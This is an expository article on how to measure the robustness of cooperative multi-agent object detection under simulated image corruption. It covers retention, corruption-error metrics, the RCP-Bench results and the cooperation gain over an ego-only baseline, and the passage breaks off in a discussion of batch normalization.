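# Measuring the robustness of multi-agent perception under degraded or adversarial visual conditions

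## Multi-agent perception, degraded images and attacked images

Cooperative perception, often called collaborative perception, means detecting objects by combining the observations of several agents. An agent is anything that takes in images and exchanges information with others, such as a connected car, a camera unit on a roadside pole, a drone or a software model. Research has concentrated on road traffic, where one car cannot detect objects behind a parked lorry or far beyond a crowded junction, but an agent in another position often can.

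The second viewpoint also brings a second set of images that fog, a dead camera or a deliberate attack can spoil. The damage to one agent's images then reaches the other agents along with the useful information. A robustness factor would be any single number meant to summarise how well the team's performance holds up under such conditions. The literature has no settled quantity of that name, partly because "holds up" can mean several things.

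### From two cameras to one list of boxes

Consider a car approaching a junction where a camera stands on a pole. The car is the ego agent, meaning that its detections are the ones that count. The roadside unit is a collaborator, an agent that sends information to the ego agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, write the usual camera pipeline as two equations. The first covers what each agent does by itself:

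$$F_i = E_\theta(\mathcal{I}_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_i$ are the images taken by agent $i$, and $E_\theta$ is an encoder, a neural network with the same weights on every agent. Its output $F_i$ is a feature map, a grid of ground cells seen from above, where each cell holds numbers that encode what the network found there.

A camera doesn't record distance, so the encoder has to estimate it. A common component for this, Lift-Splat-Shoot, assigns a probability to each of a range of distances for every pixel. It then spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities and projects the result onto the ground grid. A degraded image can therefore make the encoder miss a vehicle or place it in the wrong cell.

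The roadside unit (agent 1) sends its map to the car (agent 0). The two maps have different origins and headings, so the car uses the known positions of both agents to shift and rotate the incoming map into its own coordinates, the step $\mathcal{T}_{1\to 0}$ below. A fusion module $\Phi$ merges the aligned maps, and a detection head $H$ turns the merged map into boxes:

$$\hat{Y} = H(\Phi(F_0, \mathcal{T}_{1\to 0}(F_1)))$$

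Each box in $\hat{Y}$ has a position, a size, a heading and a confidence. Some fusion modules take the larger of the two values in each cell. Others use attention, which computes a weight for each agent at each location and gives the network a way to discount a poor map. But Wang and colleagues point out that most cooperative methods implicitly assume that every incoming map resembles the ones from training.

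### Scoring the boxes

The standard score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a real object's box (shared volume divided by combined volume) reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for AP@0.5 and 0.7 for AP@0.7, so AP@0.7 is stricter about slightly misplaced boxes.

Suppose a scene contains four cars and the detector outputs five boxes, which from most to least confident are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. At each newly found car, the share of boxes so far that are correct is 1/1, then 2/2, then 3/4. The detector misses the fourth car, which contributes zero. The score is the average over the four cars, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 68.75 on the 100-point scale. If fog hides the third detected car and its box disappears, the score falls to (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) /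 4, or 50.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues measured 56.81 AP@0.5 for a public detector whose accompanying file lists 52.91. This gap of about four points comes from evaluation alone and is as large as some of the effects that robustness studies report, so any ratio of "bad" to "clean" accuracy should use the same code to compute both numbers.

### OPV2V and DAIR-V2X

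Much of the evidence on cooperative cameras comes from two datasets. One is *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), which was generated with the driving simulator CARLA. It has 11,464 frames from 73 scenes, with two to seven connected cars in each frame and about three on average. Each car has four cameras that together cover 360 degrees, and there are no roadside units. The original benchmark tested only LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of distance points. Later researchers added camera models.

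Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *DAIR-V2X*, recorded real traffic at 28 intersections in Beijing. The cooperative part, DAIR-V2X-C, matches the example above: one car with a forward-looking camera and one roadside camera. For 9,311 pairs of frames taken at nearly the same moment, the dataset has joint labels covering what either side could see. (The name has a trap in it. Du, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RCP-Bench*, a benchmark of cooperative detectors under simulated image faults, use "DAIR-V2X-C" for a corrupted version of the data.)

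Real recordings show the value of a roadside camera for detecting distant objects. In *EMIFF*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) counted 16,934 objects 50 to 100 metres from the car, and about three quarters of them were closer to the roadside camera. At that range, their detector scored 0.20 AP with the car's camera alone and 6.63 with the roadside camera alone.

Those very low scores are typical of cameras on this dataset. In the 2026 normalization study, a camera model trained on DAIR-V2X-C reached 10.83 AP@0.5 with clean images from both the car and the roadside, and 1.65 with the car alone. The study advises reading its results on this dataset for direction rather than magnitude. Ratios need particular caution, because a loss of only two points from a clean score of 10.83 is a fall of almost a fifth.

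### Early, intermediate and late fusion

The pipeline described above is intermediate fusion, in which agents exchange neural-network features. In early fusion, they exchange raw sensor data, and the ego agent runs one detector over all of it. In late fusion, each agent runs its own detector and sends only the resulting bounding boxes, which the ego agent merges with its own.

*Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection via Feature Flow Prediction* (2023) calculates message sizes for LiDAR: a scan of 100,000 points at 16 bytes each takes 1.6 million bytes, ten bounding boxes at 32 bytes each take 320 bytes, and a feature map of 100 × 100 × 100 values at four bytes each takes 4 million bytes. The feature map is larger than the raw scan, so intermediate fusion saves bandwidth only if the network also compresses the map. In *Flow-Based Feature Fusion for Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative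 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2023) compress a map of 384 × 288 × 288 values to 12 × 36 × 36, which reduces it from about 127 million bytes to about 62,000 at four bytes a value.

The camera figures below come from the EMIFF experiments on DAIR-V2X-C. The transmission times are calculated from the 27 megabits per second that Xu and colleagues cite for vehicle-to-vehicle broadcasting, and they ignore all overhead.

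| Fusion | What the roadside unit sends | Average message | Time on the link | AP@0.5 (3D boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Images | 550.84 KB | about 163 ms | 12.72 |
| Intermediate | Compressed image features | 32.64 KB | about 10 ms | 15.61 |
| Late | Boxes | 0.28 KB | under 0.1 ms | 11.99 |

The rows come from different networks, so the stage of fusion does not explain the whole difference in score. EMIFF also differs from the pipeline above in that the roadside unit sends features still in image form, with its camera parameters, and the car projects them into 3D. The times are more informative, because the dataset's frames are a tenth of a second apart and an early-fusion message would occupy the link for longer than that. Papers also report message sizes in different units. *WaveComm* (2026), for instance, reports them as base-2 logarithms, so a difference of one means twice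 the data.

The choice of fusion method also affects how degraded images influence shared perception. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *General Collaborative Intelligence*, that late fusion shares information only after each agent has produced its own detections. If noise makes the roadside detector miss a pedestrian, the detector sends no bounding box, and the car never receives the faint evidence that might have confirmed its own faint detection. Early fusion keeps that evidence but risks delivering it too late to use. Intermediate fusion keeps some of it but lets corrupted features into the ego agent's own computation.

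### Teams of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text. A team of such models, say one on each of several drones, need not share a ground grid. The models can instead exchange sentences or image tokens, which are pieces of an encoded picture. Sentences can lose even more of the underlying evidence than late fusion does. If one model misreads a blurred lorry as a bus shelter, it may report a bus shelter to its neighbours without mentioning the blur. They may then treat the report as fact, and if they repeat the error instead of catching it, the agents fail together. AP does not apply to sentences, so evaluators have to score answers or task results instead. *AirCopBench* is a benchmark of this kind for multi-drone perception, created because earlier multi-image tests mostly used high-quality images from a single agent.

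### Environment, sensor and attacker

Bad images have three broad sources, and they differ in how many agents they can reach.

Environmental causes of degradation include fog, snow, darkness and glare, and the number of agents they affect depends on location. Nightfall affects every camera at a junction, while a low sun may blind the roadside camera and leave the car's view clear. Wang and colleagues argue that such degradations rarely hit all agents at once, since a collaborator may be in a fog bank that the ego agent has already left. That is plausible for glare and patchy fog, but less so for night or heavy snow, and they offer no field data on how often each case occurs. In their OPV2V tests, severe simulated fog on only the collaborators' cameras lowered one detector's AP@0.5 from 56.81 to 37.25. When the ego agent's cameras had the same fog too, the score was 0.66. When one cause makes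 several agents fail at once, as in that test, the event is called a common-cause failure.

Sensor faults include dead cameras, lost frames, blur from vibration, and electronic noise. They usually begin with one agent, although identical hardware or software could spread the same fault across a fleet. *RCDN* (2024) introduced OPV2V-N, a dataset for cooperative perception with failed cameras. Sensor faults also include timing errors, in which two working cameras capture different moments. Yu and colleagues simulated this problem in the DAIR-V2X benchmark by replacing each roadside LiDAR scan with an older one. Late fusion fell from 41.90 AP to 40.21 when the scans were one frame old and to 35.29 when they were two frames old. Software can correct part of this loss. In the 2023 flow-based system, a 200-millisecond delay lowered accuracy by 5.61 points when the car used the roadside features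 as they arrived, but by 0.34 points when it first projected them forward in time.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. An attacker can alter the scene, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle or a sign. Every agent whose camera has the pattern in view may be affected, though perhaps not equally, since each sees it from a different angle and distance. An attacker can also alter the messages between agents, by taking control of a collaborator, or the link to it, and changing the features or boxes sent to the ego agent. A false message can harm every agent that receives it, even in good weather and with clean lenses. The threat model specifies what an attacker knows, controls and may change, and a claim of robustness to attack means little without one. An attack and an accidental fault can look the same to the ego agent. Zhang and colleagues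 put compromised and miscalibrated agents in the same failure category, in which either can inject corrupted features faster than fusion rejects them, until the team's estimate is worse than the best single agent's.

### Four meanings of stable performance

Researchers who call a team stable under these conditions may mean any of four things, and each implies that a robustness factor should measure something different.

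Stability can mean high retention, where retention is the team's accuracy score under a bad condition divided by its score under clean conditions. In the test above, where fog affected only the collaborators, retention was 37.25 / 56.81, or about 66%.

Robustness can also mean that the team never does worse than its ego agent would alone. The ego-only baseline in that test, with the car's own cameras clean, was 38.31. The cooperation gain, which is the team's score minus that baseline, was −1.06 points. The detector had kept two thirds of its accuracy, but it would have scored slightly higher without its collaborators' data.

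Stability can mean that no attacker within a stated threat model can push the score below a certain floor. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of single vehicles, distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns worst cases, from robustness to shifts such as weather, which concerns the average. A team can score well on average across many kinds of fog and blur and still have no such floor under attack.

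Finally, stability can mean that the team still completes its task, for example that the car crosses the junction without a collision or the drones find their target. AP is of little use for judging this, because missing a parked car 90 metres away lowers it as much as missing one directly ahead.

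## Measuring the accuracy kept under simulated image faults

Retention is the share of a team's clean accuracy that remains under a bad condition. It is the easiest of the four meanings to test. A researcher uses software to add fog, blur or noise at set strengths to the images in a labelled dataset, then reruns the detector and averages the drops in accuracy. Benchmark builders did this first with photographs of single objects, then with one car's cameras, and later with teams.

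The case for simulated faults is strong and mostly practical. Adding fog to an image doesn't move the cars in it, so the original labels still apply, and a new test takes computing time rather than months of driving in bad weather. *RoboBEV* (2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name for the cameras on a single car, and *Benchmarking and Improving Bird’s Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* applied it to 33 models. The benchmark's 866,736 images were made by applying eight faults at three severities to 36,114 originals.

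Simulation also lets researchers test every detector on exactly the same images. Wang and colleagues fix the random seed for each combination of frame, agent, camera, fault and severity, so no method can score higher just because its images had thinner fog. Since nothing else in the scene changes, any loss of accuracy comes from the fault. Real snowfall doesn't allow this control, because traffic, light and road surface change along with the snow.

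### Mean corruption error and resilience rate

The usual formulas descend from a test of image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the test photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and applied 15 corruptions at five strengths each. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of photographs that a network misclassifies under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The corruption error divides the network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, and the mean corruption error (mCE) averages the result over the 15 corruptions:

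$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

Some corruptions are harder than others, and dividing a model's error by AlexNet's puts the results on a common scale. A value under 100% means the model made fewer errors than AlexNet on the same damaged photographs.

A good classifier makes fewer errors in fog partly because it makes fewer errors everywhere. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), therefore adds a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Suppose a network misclassifies 20% of clean photographs and 50% of foggy ones, while AlexNet misclassifies 40% and 60%. The network's corruption error is 50/60, or 83%, because it makes fewer errors than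 AlexNet in fog. Its relative corruption error is 30/20, or 150%, because fog raised its error by 30 points and AlexNet's by only 20. In the real results, newer networks also made fewer errors on damaged photographs than AlexNet, but the relative values suggested that robustness in itself had declined between AlexNet and its successor ResNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the test corruptions. These corruptions stand in for conditions absent from the network's training, so if a network is trained on all 75 combinations, its score on them is no longer any evidence of how it handles unfamiliar conditions.

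Detectors have an AP score and no simple error rate, so object detection needed a different numerator. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) drops the reference network and reports a detector's retention, averaged over the corruptions. The AP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on the simple photographs of the PASCAL VOC dataset, a retention of about 60%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, the same model kept 33%. A retention figure measured on one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to another.

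RoboBEV reports both kinds of measure. It scores detectors with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes. Its mean corruption error uses $1 - \mathrm{NDS}$ as the error and a detector called DETR3D as the reference. Its resilience rate is retention, averaged over three severities $l$:

$$\mathrm{RR}_c = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} \mathrm{NDS}_{c,l}}{3 \times \mathrm{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

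Two detectors can perform equally well on damaged images and still have very different resilience rates. DETR3D has a clean score of 0.4224 and a mean resilience rate of 70.77%, while Sparse4D has a clean score of 0.5438 and a mean resilience rate of 55.04%. Multiplying the two figures gives a score on damaged images of 0.299 for both detectors, and their mean corruption errors are also nearly equal (100.00 and 100.01). Sparse4D's resilience rate is much lower only because its clean score is higher. Across the models RoboBEV covers, mean corruption error followed the clean score closely, while resilience varied widely between detectors with similar clean scores.

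### RCP-Bench with the same fault on every agent

Du and colleagues carried the method over to teams. RCP-Bench uses the relative corruption error (RCE), which for a fault $c$ is

$$\mathrm{RCE}_c = \frac{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}_c}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

This is one minus retention and, despite the similar name, involves no reference model. The mean over all faults is the mRCE. Because the clean score is the same in every term, the mean AP on corrupted images equals $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}} \times (1 - \mathrm{mRCE})$, so any two of these three numbers determine the third.

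Du and colleagues tested ten models on three corrupted datasets: OPV2V-C, DAIR-V2X-C and V2XSet-C, the last of which derives from a simulated dataset with both cars and roadside units. The catalogue has 14 faults at five severities:

- excessive brightness and darkness
- fog, frost and snow
- defocus, motion and zoom blur
- Gaussian, impulse and shot noise
- colour quantization, which reduces the number of colours in the image
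- camera crash, in which the images from some viewpoints disappear
- timing misalignment, which moves the collaborators' frames forward or backward in time

DAIR-V2X-C has only 13 of the simulated faults. Its car and roadside unit have one camera each, so a camera crash would remove one of them altogether.

In Du and colleagues' Global Interference scenario, the ego agent and all its collaborators have the same fault. Variants add timing misalignment to another fault, give different agents different faults, or move the test to a town absent from the model's training data. Two further scenarios measure how much collaborators help when only the ego agent has bad images, and how much they harm when only they have bad images.

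The table gives the losses at AP@0.5 on OPV2V-C under Global Interference for seven models that fuse neural-network features, with the mean and range across all seven. AttFuse combines the agents' features by attention, and V2X-ViT uses a transformer, a network built from many attention layers. The table omits late fusion because its published losses at AP@0.3 and AP@0.5 are identical to two decimals for 13 of the 14 faults, which looks like a copying error.

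| Fault | Mean loss (%) | Range (%) | AttFuse (%) | V2X-ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 84.3 | 69.7–98.5 | 76.9 | 85.5 |
| Impulse noise | 84.3 | 74.2–95.6 | 75.3 | 86.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 83.8 | 74.2–95.4 | 75.3 | 87.3 |
| Frost | 81.5 | 72.6–94.0 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| Snow | 79.6 | 68.8–86.3 | 82.6 | 80.9 |
| Fog | 71.0 | 66.6–74.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Darkness | 66.9 | 52.1–83.2 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
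| Defocus blur | 59.3 | 49.4–81.1 | 49.8 | 63.2 |
| Camera crash | 54.6 | 39.9–65.8 | 39.9 | 62.5 |
| Zoom blur | 52.1 | 38.5–65.9 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Motion blur | 41.5 | 28.6–58.7 | 40.6 | 46.8 |
| Brightness | 39.5 | 21.9–74.0 | 42.4 | 26.5 |
| Colour quantization | 30.9 | 25.9–39.6 | 30.0 | 29.2 |
| Timing misalignment | 18.4 | 16.9–19.9 | 19.9 | 18.3 |

These losses are large, averaging about 61% over all faults and all seven models. Shot noise cut DiscoNet's AP from 47.3 to 0.7. Noise did the most damage, followed by frost and snow. Timing misalignment did the least, which is unsurprising because it leaves the ego agent's own images untouched. The losses were similar across models for some faults and very different for others. All seven models lost between two thirds and three quarters of their accuracy in fog, but under brightness changes V2VNet lost 22% and F-Cooper lost 74%.

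Comparing histograms of pixel values before and after a fault is a poor way to predict these losses without running a detector. Du and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise shifted the histograms least yet caused some of the largest losses, while colour quantization shifted them clearly and caused losses of only 26 to 40%. They also name snow as a fault with a visible shift and a small loss, but their own figures for OPV2V-C contradict that. RoboBEV's builders found the same mismatch with motion blur, which barely changes the histogram but lowered DETR3D's score by 37%. A histogram counts how many pixels have each value and ignores where they are, so blur can smear every edge in a picture and leave the counts almost unchanged.

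"Severity 3" is a setting in the software that simulates the fault, and no common unit relates severity 3 of fog to severity 3 of noise. If pixel statistics can't supply such a unit, an average over faults combines results from faults whose relative strength is unknown.

### AttFuse, V2X-ViT and the clean score

The main objection to a relative measure is that a weak detector can do well on it. A detector that scored 5 AP in every condition, clear or foggy, would have a relative error of zero and be useless on the road. RCP-Bench has a less extreme case. At AP@0.5 on OPV2V-C, the mean relative error is 56.95% for AttFuse and 62.10% for V2X-ViT, so AttFuse ranks as more robust. But on clean images V2X-ViT scores 58.61 AP and AttFuse 37.13. Averaged over the 14 faults, V2X-ViT still scores about 22.2 AP and AttFuse 16.0, so V2X-ViT is the better detector on damaged images too.

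AttFuse keeps a larger share of its accuracy than V2X-ViT does (43.05% against 37.90%, a ratio of 1.14), but V2X-ViT starts with 1.58 times as much accuracy, so it remains more accurate under the faults. The relative and absolute rankings differ whenever the ratio of starting accuracies exceeds the ratio of shares kept.

How often this happens depends on details of the test that have little to do with robustness:

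| Test | Model | Clean AP | Mean AP, corrupted | Mean relative error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V-C, AP@0.3 | AttFuse | 56.63 | 22.96 | 59.46 |
| | V2X-ViT | 73.16 | 31.16 | 57.41 |
| OPV2V-C, AP@0.5 | AttFuse | 37.13 | 15.99 | 56.95 |
| | V2X-ViT | 58.61 | 22.2 | 62.10 |
| OPV2V-C, AP@0.7 | AttFuse | 12.90 | 7.06 | 45.27 |
| | V2X-ViT | 31.41 | 10.63 | 66.15 |
| V2XSet-C, AP@0.5 | AttFuse | 38.51 | 16.69 | 56.64 |
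| | V2X-ViT | 50.35 | 23.34 | 53.64 |

V2X-ViT has higher corrupted AP than AttFuse in all four tests and lower relative error in two. AttFuse has lower relative error only on OPV2V-C at the stricter overlap thresholds, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. At AP@0.7, AttFuse's clean accuracy is so low that a fault cannot reduce it much. Low clean accuracy also explains F-Cooper's negative relative error of −3.04% under motion blur, where its AP@0.7 rises slightly from 11.52 to 11.87. F-Cooper also has the lowest mean relative error of all the models at AP@0.7, though its AP on corrupted images is only 6.82.

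Most benchmarks report two measures of robustness. RCP-Bench gives corrupted AP and relative error, while RoboBEV gives mean corruption error and resilience rate. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which tests a training method for classifiers, reports both the plain average error and the AlexNet-weighted version. Reporting both takes little extra work and lets readers catch mistakes. For V2X-ViT on V2XSet-C at AP@0.7, the RCP-Bench supplement lists a mean relative error of −41.20%, which would mean that image corruption improved the detector by about two fifths, but the 14 entries listed above that figure average about 48%.

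The relative measure is most informative when comparing models with nearly equal clean scores. V2VNet, DiscoNet and a simple model that keeps the largest of the agents' values in each cell all score between 45.9 and 47.3 on clean OPV2V-C images at AP@0.5. Their mean relative errors are 67.96%, 61.27% and 57.71%, and here their AP on corrupted images (14.9, 18.3 and 19.4) ranks them in the same order. These differences can't come from clean accuracy, so they reflect how each model handles corrupted images.

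If both numbers are reported and they conflict, the one to use depends on the question. Someone choosing a detector for a snowy city needs to know how much accuracy remains, and should choose V2X-ViT. Someone testing whether a change in training made a detector more robust needs to know whether its accuracy losses shrank by more than its clean score would explain. A robustness factor in the strict sense is a single number, so it can only address one of these questions or blend the two.

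### Losses that disappear into the average

An average over faults can rise while accuracy under one of them falls. Du and colleagues made two changes to AttFuse. They re-estimated the network's normalization statistics (the means and variances it uses to rescale its features) on the incoming images, and they trained it with RCP-Mix, which mixes feature statistics between the vehicles in a scene. Together, the changes raised the mean corrupted AP@0.5 on OPV2V-C from 15.99 to 28.85 and the clean score from 37.13 to 43.12. Accuracy in snow rose from 6.46 to 30.65, but accuracy with crashed cameras fell from 22.30 to 19.14. Re-estimating the statistics alone had a similar effect on CoBEVT, another detector, raising its average by 12 points and lowering its camera-crash score by almost seven. A fleet that mainly faces camera failures could therefore do worse with the version that has the higher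 average.

RCP-Bench's main tables give one figure per fault, which also hides the effect of severity. In those tables, V2X-ViT keeps 15.6 AP in darkness. In a separate test that gave different faults to different agents, evidently at a harsher setting, the same model scored 2.66 when all cameras were dark. It scored 7.25 when the ego agent's cameras were dark and the collaborators' had motion blur, and 12.36 when those two faults were swapped.

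Benchmark averages leave out some failures because benchmark builders choose severities at which detectors still partly work. The RoboBEV team wanted levels that do not entirely destroy performance, and *RESBev* (2026), which follows the RoboBEV protocol, sets its own levels to avoid excessive drops. Limiting severity keeps the test able to rank detectors, which it couldn't do if they all scored zero, but it also leaves out the point at which a system collapses. When the RoboBEV team deleted all LiDAR data from detectors trained on cameras and LiDAR together, none worked, so the team instead scored them with only the points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, shrank the LiDAR's field of view to nothing for two such detectors. Accuracy dropped to zero although the cameras still worked, while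 losing the cameras caused only a mild decline, a difference that averaging the two results would hide.

Even under a single kind of weather, a drop in accuracy does not necessarily show what went wrong. In *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked why a team of agents loses a vehicle that it had detected correctly. To test whether the cause is snow or fog spoiling the measurements of the vehicle itself, they took LiDAR scans from CoInfra, a dataset recorded by real roadside units in rain, snow, freezing rain and clear weather. They deleted points in a pattern derived from bad-weather recordings, but only outside the boxes around labelled objects, so every point on the vehicles stayed in place. The detector was the LiDAR version of V2X-ViT.

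After the deletion, the team lost 72 of the 326 vehicles it had detected correctly, or 22%. Deleting the same number of background points at random caused it to lose only 10 to 18. In 47 of the 72 cases, the receiving unit could not detect the vehicle alone before or after the deletion, so the lost detection had depended on cooperation. The deletion also produced 18 new correct detections, so a count of correct detections would have shown a net fall of 54, or 17%. That count would not have shown that the vehicles' own measurements were intact.

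Ma and colleagues then looked for where the damage occurred. In the damaged scans, they replaced the network's features around each vehicle, just before fusion, with the features from the undamaged scan. This recovered 71 of the 72 missed vehicles, and the 254 that had still been detected remained so. The same replacement in three other regions of equal area recovered none. So the change in the background caused the missed detections by altering the features around the vehicles.

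The remedy also varies from case to case. In a smaller set of 31 such losses, the detector still produced an accurate box for 19 vehicles but failed to select it. It produced no accurate box for the other 12. Better ranking of the boxes could therefore help only with the 19, but AP counts all 31 as misses.

The study is strong evidence that this kind of failure exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is. The test used LiDAR and nobody has repeated it on cameras, though camera networks also compute the features of one spot from its surroundings. The counts can include the same vehicle several times, from different views and moments. In simulation, weather-pattern deletion lost only 8 of 216 detections, compared with 2 to 4 for random deletion. On three public recordings with another detector, the weather pattern was not consistently worse than random deletion.

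### Whose faults, and with what weights

The choice of faults varies between catalogues. RoboBEV has eight and RCP-Bench has 14. *DSRC* (2024), a cooperative LiDAR study, has six, including missing laser beams and crosstalk between sensors. *MSC-Bench*, for single vehicles, combines camera and LiDAR faults in 16 ways. RESBev lists seven natural faults together with three deliberate attacks, although only the attacks can be deliberately timed. Wang and colleagues follow RCP-Bench but use only four faults on OPV2V, at severities 3 and 5, including one of their own, a black rectangle covering a quarter or half of each image. An average over those four can't be converted into an average over the original 14.

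Faults with the same name can differ in strength between benchmarks. DETR3D lost 7% of its score to fog in RoboBEV, while every model in the table above lost at least 66%. *CoopDiff* (2026) reports severe losses for all its baseline methods under motion blur as well as fog, whereas motion blur was among the milder faults in RCP-Bench. The detectors and datasets differ too, but these results don't justify calling any fault the most dangerous in general. Measures with the same name can also differ. In *Diff-KD* (2026), another cooperative method, mRCE stands for "mean Relative Calibration Error" and averages the losses at AP@0.5 and AP@0.7 over seven faults, so it can't be compared with the mRCE of RCP-Bench.

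Pooling images with different faults and computing AP once can also give a result several points away from the average of the separate AP scores. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the pooled method, with six kinds of fault. In the CoInfra data, V2X-ViT scored 45.78 AP@0.7 for cars in rain, 21.96 in snow and 22.51 in freezing rain. The plain mean of the three is 30.1, but the pooled score is 25.70, partly because the test has far more views in freezing rain than in rain. Neither figure shows that accuracy in snow was less than half that in rain.

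Ma and colleagues found a larger effect from an even smaller detail, the order in which evaluation code processes predicted boxes. They added a repair step to a published cooperative detector. When they ranked all predicted boxes by confidence across the whole test, the step raised AP@0.7 by up to 0.35 points. The detector's own evaluation code takes the boxes in frame order, and under that rule the same boxes scored 2.79 to 3.98 points below the unrepaired detector. Benchmark results are therefore comparable within one catalogue and one evaluation script, but much less so across different ones.

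Even if every study used the same script to simulate faults, researchers would still have to choose how to weight them. An equal average over 14 faults gives the three kinds of noise 21% of the total and darkness only 7%, although cars routinely drive at night. Another defensible choice is to weight each fault by how often it occurs multiplied by how much harm a missed object would do. That would require field data on frequency and a judgement about harm that no image dataset contains, and the weights would differ between a mining site and a school district. Mean corruption error also weights faults unequally, because it divides by the errors of a reference model such as AlexNet or DETR3D. Each additional error therefore counts for less under a fault that the reference model handled badly.

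Changing the weight given to each image fault alters some rankings but not others. On OPV2V-C at AP@0.5, AttFuse has a slightly lower mean relative error than F-Cooper, 56.95% against 57.08%. Without brightness, F-Cooper leads, 55.8% to 58.1%. AttFuse's lead over V2X-ViT is more stable and remains when the three kinds of noise are excluded, at 51.8% to 55.5%. But for an operator who cares only about fog, frost and snow, those two tie at 78.6%, with 8.0 AP left for AttFuse and 12.5 for V2X-ViT.

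## Measuring the team against an agent working alone

Retention compares a team's performance on damaged images with its performance on clean ones. But a car at a foggy junction can't switch to clean images; it can either use what the roadside camera sends or rely only on its own detections. The second view of robustness is therefore that bad input from others must never leave the ego agent worse off than it would be alone.

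The case for this standard is that cooperation is optional. The ego agent can't inspect a collaborator's lens, but it can always fall back on its own cameras. If cooperation makes a car miss a pedestrian that its own cameras had detected, the car would have been safer working alone, no matter how much of its usual accuracy the team keeps. The same reasoning applies to malicious collaborators, who choose their messages to do damage.

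### The share of cooperation gain kept

The share of the cooperation gain that survives a fault is

$$G = \frac{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{fault}} - \mathrm{AP}_{\text{ego}}}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}_{\text{ego}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{fault}}$ is the team's score under the fault, $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}$ is its score on clean images, and $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{ego}}$ is the ego-only baseline. A value of 1 means the fault did not lower the team's score. A value of 0 means the ego agent would do equally well alone, and a negative value means its collaborators are making it perform worse.

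The share of gain kept can be much lower than retention, as in the OPV2V fog test by Wang and colleagues. With severity-5 fog on the collaborators' cameras only, AttFuse had a retention of 0.66, but its share of gain kept was (37.25 − 38.31) / (56.81 − 38.31), or −0.06. The team did slightly worse than an agent working alone, although the retention suggests only moderate damage.

If the baseline is fixed, the two measures are related by a simple formula. Let $R$ be retention and $b$ the ego-only score divided by the clean team's score. Then

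$$G = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

In this test $b$ is 0.67, so the team has to keep 67% of its clean accuracy to match the ego agent alone. It stayed just above that point under fog at severity 3 (38.85 AP, 68% retention, 3% of the gain) and fell below it under motion blur at severity 5 (36.48 AP, 64% retention, −10% of the gain). For a single detector, retention and $G$ rank the faults in the same order, but $G$ also shows where cooperation starts to do harm. That point varies between detectors and datasets, so no single retention figure identifies it for all of them.

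Some papers report the gain in points instead. *Diff-KD*, for example, reports average leads over an ego-only detector of 21.80 and 38.64 points on OPV2V, at two overlap thresholds, across seven faults. The standard requires the gain to stay positive under every fault, which an average can't show.

### How one car's foggy camera affects another car's detections

The harm begins in the encoder's batch-normalization layers. Such a layer rescales each channel of the network's internal values by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation:

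$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network also stores running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from its clean training images and uses those averages on every later image. The AttFuse model in these tests has 75 such layers, all in the encoder that each agent runs on its own images.

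Fog changes the values that reach these layers, so the stored mean and variance no longer fit them. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 3,445 feature maps from collaborators. The average normalized distance from clean training features rose from 0.36 with clean cameras to between 0.54 and 0.63 at severity 5, depending on the fault. Local variance fell from 0.51 to between 0.34 and 0.39, meaning neighbouring cells had become more alike. The ego agent's own features are still intact at this stage, but its detections suffer when the fusion module merges those features with a collaborator's map unlike the ones it was trained on.

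A standard repair is to recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on the incoming images, but this can damage the ego agent's features too. Simulators usually run all agents through the encoder in one batch, so the layer computes a single mean and variance for everyone. If agent $i$ supplies a fraction $w_i$ of the values, the pooled statistics are

$$\mu_P = \sum_i w_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma_P^2 = \sum_i w_i \left[\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - \mu_P)^2\right]$$

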